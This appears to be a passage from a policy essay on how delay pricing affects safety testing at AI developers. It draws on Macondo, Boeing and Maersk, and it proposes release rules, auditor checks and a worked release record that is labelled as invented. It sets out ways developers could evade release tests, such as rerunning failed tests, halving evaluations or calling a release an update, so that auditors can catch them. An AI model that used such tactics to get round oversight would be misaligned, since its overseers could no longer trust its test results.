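 The price did harm at Macondo, if it did any, because nobody had set an estimate of the danger beside it.

### A penalty tied to pilot training

Boeing put a price on a safety measure itself when it sold the 737 MAX airliner. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training before flying the new one. The discount would have come to $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. Boeing was also under schedule pressure because Airbus had already launched a rival, the A320neo.

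The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The pilots' manual didn't describe it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The aftermath cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

At a cost of $150 million, simulator training was worth paying for if it lowered the chance of a $20 billion loss by at least 0.75 percentage points. Boeing had more than $150 million at stake, because it was promising other airlines cheap training too. But the value of the training was a matter of opinion, whereas the penalty was fixed in a contract.

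The penalty applied to training rather than delay, so the case is only indirect evidence about cost of delay. It does show a weakness in compulsory safety measures. Boeing couldn't skip the training pilots needed, because the Federal Aviation Administration decided how much that was. But the penalty gave Boeing a reason to try to persuade the regulator that pilots didn't need it.

Something similar happened at Macondo, where BP asked to put a temporary cement plug about 3,300 feet below the sea floor. US rules said such a plug should normally sit no more than 1,000 feet down, but the regulator approved the request. BP said the deeper plug was meant to protect other equipment, and the National Commission found it unclear whether the change saved any time.

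### Cost of delay at Maersk Line

The best-known favourable case is Maersk Line, a container shipping company. In *Black Swan Farming using Cost of Delay*, Arnold and Yüce (2013) describe how they introduced the method to the company's software teams, starting with the system that handles every container booking.

Before the change, one feature needed 82 hours of development and testing but took 46 weeks to deliver, including 38 weeks waiting in queues. Arnold and Yüce estimated its cost of delay at about $210,000 a week, so the waiting cost nearly $8 million.

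Putting dollar figures on requests also changed their order. The most senior person in the room had insisted that one request was the most valuable, but when the group estimated the value of the others, eight were worth more. The same kind of correction could help an AI developer whose chief executive is sure that a rival's launch rules out any delay.

By July 2011, a few months into the pilot, the average time from the priority list to live use had roughly halved from 208 days. Defects had fallen by 88% and emergency patches by 85%. The teams could deliver faster without lowering quality largely because most of the delay had been waiting, which could be cut without harm, and because they got feedback on their work sooner.

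Maersk introduced eight new practices at once, and Arnold and Yüce say cost of delay wasn't solely responsible for the results. They compare the booking system with its own past rather than with a similar system that kept its old methods. They also had an interest in the outcome. Both worked for Emergn, the consultancy involved in the project, and Arnold's own consultancy, Black Swan Farming, presents the results as evidence for the method it sells. Defects in a booking system also inconvenience Maersk and its customers but don't endanger strangers.

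Maersk's teams sorted benefits into four categories. One of them, "avoid costs", covered fines, damage to reputation and other losses that might never happen. The calculation could therefore include the value of safety work, but only for preventing harm that Maersk would pay for.

Less encouragingly, for work with an external deadline, the teams set the cost of delay at zero until the last moment they could start and still finish on time. In the paper's example, a new regulation takes effect on 1 December and the work takes 13 weeks, so delay costs nothing before 1 September and $7,692 a week after that.

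An AI developer could treat the safeguards for a release gate the same way. If the safeguards take five weeks to build and the launch is 20 weeks away, they score zero for the first 15 weeks, and the developer puts every new feature ahead of them. If the work then overruns by three weeks, the launch is three weeks late and the developer loses $150 million. With a 30% chance of such an overrun, starting three weeks earlier is worth $45 million, not zero. The method can account for this, but only if someone includes the risk of an overrun.

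Maersk's managers also wanted to "hold people to account" for their estimates by rewarding or punishing them according to how the ideas turned out. Arnold and Yüce objected that people would then propose only safe bets, such as cost savings. Their worry is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's. The managers' request suggests that a company that adopts a delay price will soon be tempted to judge staff by it.

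### What accident reports and success stories leave out

Accident inquiries study failures and consultants write up successes, so neither gives a fair sample of companies that price delay. Suppose half of all companies state a delay price and it has no effect on safety. Half of the companies in accident reports will then have one, and so will half of those in success stories. A researcher who reads only one of these sources will find many companies with a delay price and the same outcome, and could wrongly conclude that the price led to that outcome.

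The day-care experiment is the only case here that assigned its treatment at random, but it is also the least like an AI company. An AI developer could run a better test on the many small updates it makes to models already on sale. It could tell the managers of a randomly chosen half of the updates what a delay would cost, then compare how long each group tests and how many testers it requests. If it also planted some known defects, it could measure whether the tests got better or only shorter. Delaying a small update costs little, though, and managers might behave differently with a flagship model.

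Some of this evidence applies to AI developers better than the rest. AI developers, like Maersk, have queues for testers, and shortening those queues needn't reduce safety. Like BP, they can measure the cost of a day's delay much more easily than the danger it might prevent. Unlike Guide's team, they have staff whose whole job is to look for dangers, and some of those staff will object or resign if the company cuts their work. Withholding the delay price doesn't protect safety work. OpenAI shortened its testing in April 2025 without any published delay price, presumably because everyone at the company already felt the competition.

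### Compulsory and optional testing

These cases suggest that stating a delay price raises spending on testing capacity where testing is compulsory but reduces testing where it is optional, which would reconcile the two arguments. The worked example can show whether this logic holds.

For optional testing, the table uses the earlier formula for the best test length and shows the most a developer should pay to make its testers find defects twice as fast. For compulsory testing, it uses the earlier schedule of ten one-week evaluations every 20 weeks, at an illustrative $1 million a week for each team.

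| Stated cost of a week's delay | Best length of an optional test | Value of doubling the testers' speed | Best number of teams for compulsory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5.0 weeks | $28 million | 2 |
| $50 million | 1.75 weeks | $59 million | 5 |
| $200 million | None | $3.5 million | 10 |

The proposition holds for compulsory work, because the developer hires more teams to finish the same work sooner as the delay price rises. It is only partly right about optional testing. A higher price always shortens the best test, but raising the price from $10 million to $50 million also doubles what the developer should spend on faster testers. That spending collapses only when the price is so high that testing is barely worthwhile. A developer in the middle of the range could respond to a stated price by running shorter tests with a bigger budget, and might find more defects.

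The Macondo record only partly fits the proposition. The crew ran a pressure test before the blowout that no rule required, but they and their managers skipped the cement evaluation and the further checks, which were also left to the companies' judgement. For compulsory measures, the plug and the pilot training both suggest that a high enough delay price leads companies to seek exceptions. An AI developer whose release gate is its own policy can get an exception more easily, since it can rewrite the policy without asking anyone.

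Even if nobody rewrites the gate, much of the testing may be optional. The table assumes that the ten evaluations stay the same whatever the delay price. But with five teams, a developer could cut each evaluation from a week to half a week, release a week earlier, save $50 million, and still say that it had run all ten.

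## Writing release rules that hold under schedule pressure

If release rules only list the required tests, a developer can cut a test in half and still say it ran the test. The rules should also set how long testers get, which results stop a release, who can overrule those results, when to book testers and what to write down.

### Compulsory and optional tests

The cost calculation works best for problems that the developer could quickly reverse and whose losses it would bear itself, such as an irritating change in a model's writing style. A test should be compulsory if it checks for harm that would fall mostly on outsiders, or that withdrawing the model wouldn't undo.

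In the worked example, the developer gains from running the two-week test only if p, the chance of a serious defect, is above 3.8%. If the calculation also includes harm to outsiders and users' lost benefits, the test is worth running when p is above 1.4%. Between those figures, a developer that counts only its own costs and benefits will skip a test that is worth running overall. At p = 2%, making the test compulsory costs the developer $52 million on average, but the combined net gain to everyone, including the developer, is $188 million. Below 1.4%, requiring the test wastes time, so the list of compulsory tests should be short.

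The easiest way to avoid the list is to call a release an update. An update can make a model much more dangerous, as happened with GLM-5.3, so the rule should cover any change that could increase a dangerous capability. A developer can also weaken a test by running it with less compute or fewer attempts. An auditor should start with everything that reached customers in the past year, request the test results for each release or update, and compare the compute and attempts with those used for the previous release.

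### Minimum testing time

The testing period should start when testers can use the final model with its safeguards. If it starts at the end of training, the developer can use up the time setting up access. If it starts with an early version, testers may spend most of it on a model the developer won't release.

In the example, a three-week minimum costs the developer $16 million on average compared with its preferred 1.75 weeks. The extra time is worth $232 million when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

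A developer can technically meet the minimum testing period but still limit testers to a slow connection or change the model after they finish. The period should therefore pause while testers lack working access and restart after a material change. But a full restart would add $150 million to the cost of a late fix, which would give the developer a reason to leave small faults unfixed. For a narrow fix, a one-week repeat of the affected tests is a reasonable compromise.

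Auditors can check the dates in the access logs and compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

### Results that stop a release

Before testing starts, the developer should write down which results would stop the release and what would have to happen before the release could go ahead. Otherwise the people who want to launch can decide afterwards that a bad result is acceptable.

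These rules will sometimes stop the release of a sound model. At the 10% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, needless fixes cost an average of $19 million per release, or about $5 million if the developer investigates each alarm before starting a fix. The release should stay on hold during the investigation.

A developer can easily evade a release rule by repeating a failed test until the model passes. Suppose a defective model has a 40% chance of passing each time. If the developer runs the test three times and reports the best result, that chance rises to 78%. An auditor should count the runs in the computing logs, compare the total with the report, and check that the developer set the stopping rule before the first result.

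Some dangers are hard to quantify. In a February policy update, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so this safeguard no longer depended on deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. Other developers could do the same by treating an unclear result as a failure.

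A stopping rule can also cover testers' impressions, which OpenAI overruled when it shipped the GPT-4o update. For example, a written objection from two testers could hold the release for two days while someone outside the product team answers it. If delay costs $50 million a week, that hold costs about $14 million.

### Who can grant an exception

Some exceptions will be justified, for instance when a test turns out to be broken. The person who grants them shouldn't be in charge of the launch or receive a bonus that depends on its date. Waiting a day for a board committee to meet costs about $7 million.

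Owning shares gives an executive less reason to rush a release than a launch bonus does. As an illustration, suppose an executive owns $10 million of shares in a company worth $810 billion, and a week's delay costs the company $550 million. The executive's share of the loss is about $7,000, so a $200,000 bonus for launching on time would matter far more. An executive with most of their wealth in the company may still worry about how the market will react to a delay.

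The opposite risk is that someone the company blames for accidents, but never for delays, will refuse sensible requests, much as drug regulators can be too slow to approve a good drug. The company should ask for written reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

Managers can avoid asking for an exception by changing the rule. An auditor should look for policy changes in the weeks before a launch, including any use of a clause that relaxes safeguards because a rival has released a similar model. The auditor should also read the bonus plans and the log of exception requests. If managers made 20 requests and nobody refused any, the approval is probably a formality.

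### Booking testers before training ends

Developers should reserve testers while the model is still in training, and book them for some extra time in case training overruns. At $1 million a week for each team, keeping three teams free for an extra week costs $3 million. That expense is worthwhile if, without it, the chance of a week's wait for testers is above 6%.

Booking testers in advance doesn't help if training finishes ten days late and the release date stays the same. The release date should therefore move with the date testers receive the model. An auditor can compare the planned and actual dates for both. If testers received the model late but it was released on time, somebody probably cut the testing short.

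### A written record of C, p and L

The developer should record its estimates of C, p and L before the decision. This takes little staff time and needn't delay the release. The larger drawback may be legal, because if the company estimated a 5% chance of a serious defect and released the model anyway, a plaintiff could use the record against it. Staff may respond by writing estimates too vague to check.

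The developer can compare C with sales after release, but p is much harder to check. Even if every release has a 20% chance of a serious defect, there is an 11% chance that ten releases will have none. It helps to predict something more common as well, such as how many ways around the safeguards users will report in the first month.

Staff who want to launch can also choose a value of p that favors launching. An auditor with a dozen records should check whether the estimates of p keep falling just below the break-even point. The company shouldn't tie anyone's pay to these estimates.

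### What current policies and laws require

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a minimum testing time before release. Anthropic's closest measure is an experimental 14-day wait after training ends, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait restricts only research use, so the company could sell the model in the meantime. The 30 days in the US government's voluntary review are a maximum, not a minimum. In September, campaigners used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the White House to publish the framework for these reviews.

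OpenAI goes furthest in separating safety from launch authority. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, though the committee doesn't have to use this power.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. It describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This makes it difficult to list in advance every result that would stop a release.

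Anthropic has some oversight from outside its management. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews may come too late to affect a release. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May and expected the company to revise the public version.

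Embedded evaluators can see problems sooner. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Evaluators with this access could check hand-over dates, count test runs and talk to staff about pressure to launch. But in Amodei's proposal their job is to verify and report, and he doesn't list stopping a release among their tasks.

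Anthropic can also limit what outside assessors publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Test dates and a log of exceptions would reveal much less to rivals than research results or a sales forecast, so a developer could agree never to redact the dates or the log.

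Embedded evaluation is expensive, but less so than delay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, which is what a ten-day delay to one of its models would cost at the earlier estimate of $140 million a week. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

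The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

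*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline it has and release several models before its first audit ends. The January standards would be a good place to add a minimum testing time.

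California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't specify how long developers must test or who must approve a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as much as the developer in the worked example loses in three and a half hours of delay.

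SB 53 could still make a voluntary rule harder to break. If a developer put a three-week minimum in its published framework, ignoring it would be a violation, and the developer would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. These requirements also give companies a reason to leave such promises out of the framework. Anthropic has separate compliance documents for SB 53, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU's code of practice. An auditor should check whether the strictest promises appear in the legal document or only in the voluntary policy.

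| Arrangement | Minimum testing time | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework and board committee | None | The committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | None in its capability thresholds | Trustees can request outside review of risk reports |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None announced | None announced; they verify and report |
| White House Accord | None | The board committee oversees fixes, with no stated power over release dates |
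| SB 53 | None | None; mainly disclosure |

### The case against fixed rules

Fixed rules can make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and it says the extra days helped staff draw out more of the model's capabilities and produce better evaluations. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the 2026 rewrite says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts.

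Rules also go out of date. One of Anthropic's 2024 tests used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and leading models can now complete longer ones. A developer learns very little from a required test that every new model passes or every new model fails.

Even a good release test may come too late. METR argues in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing the risk of misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its public release. A model can do damage before it is released, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff who have a release checklist to finish may also spend too little time on dangers that aren't on it.

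Some of these problems have practical remedies. Each test could expire after a year unless the company renews it, with no changes allowed in the two months before a planned launch. A minimum testing time gives testers more room than Anthropic's old rule, which put them under time pressure by setting a maximum interval between evaluations. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei proposes that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from liability, to discourage developers from doing only what the checklist requires.

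The main argument for keeping fixed rules is that judgement is least reliable just before a launch. If a manager under pressure doubles the worked example's C to $100 million and halves p to 2.5%, no test is justified under the formula. The same pressure encourages both changes, and neither would look outrageous in a meeting.

A two-week minimum costs the developer less than $1 million on average compared with perfect judgement, and it pays for itself if managers would otherwise skip the test in 2% of releases. A three-week minimum pays off for the developer only if managers would otherwise skip the test in about 38% of releases, but it is better for everyone even if they would never skip it. Companies may therefore accept a short minimum voluntarily, while a longer one probably needs outside pressure or a law.

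### A completed release record

The release, events and test results in this record are invented, and the figures are the illustrative ones from the worked example. Day 0 is when testers receive the final model.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Release | New flagship model, available only on the developer's servers |
| Cost of delay (C) | $50 million a week for the developer, plus $150 million a week in lost benefits to users |
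| Chance of a serious defect (p) | 5%; testers' estimates ranged from 2% to 10% |
| Loss if missed (L) | $5 billion for the developer, $50 billion for everyone |
| Cost of fixing it first | $200 million |
| Testing speed | Testers find 39% of remaining defects each week |
| Booking | Three teams, reserved eight weeks before training ended; $10 million including computing |
| Compulsory tests | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception |
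| Testing time | Minimum three weeks; best length 1.75 weeks for the developer, 3.7 weeks for everyone |
| Stopping results | Fixed ten days before day 0; one example is completing the simulated cyberattack in any run |
| Results | No stopping result in 40 runs, all reported; two testers objected in writing on day 9 and received an answer on day 11 |
| Exception | On day 14 the product team asked to skip the third week, which would have gained the developer $14 million on average. The board committee refused because everyone together would have lost $172 million |
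| Remaining risk | 1.2% chance of a serious defect; expected loss $58 million for the developer, $580 million for everyone |
| A fourth week | Would cost the developer $28 million on balance and leave everyone $27 million better off |
| Decision | Release on day 22. The committee judged the benefit of a fourth week too small to be sure of, given the range of estimates for p. No one who approved the release has a launch bonus |
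| Model check | Fingerprints of the tested and released models match |
| Review after six months | C was closer to $41 million. No serious defect had appeared, but users found 14 ways around the safeguards in the first month, against a forecast of five. The starting estimate of p for the next model is 8% |
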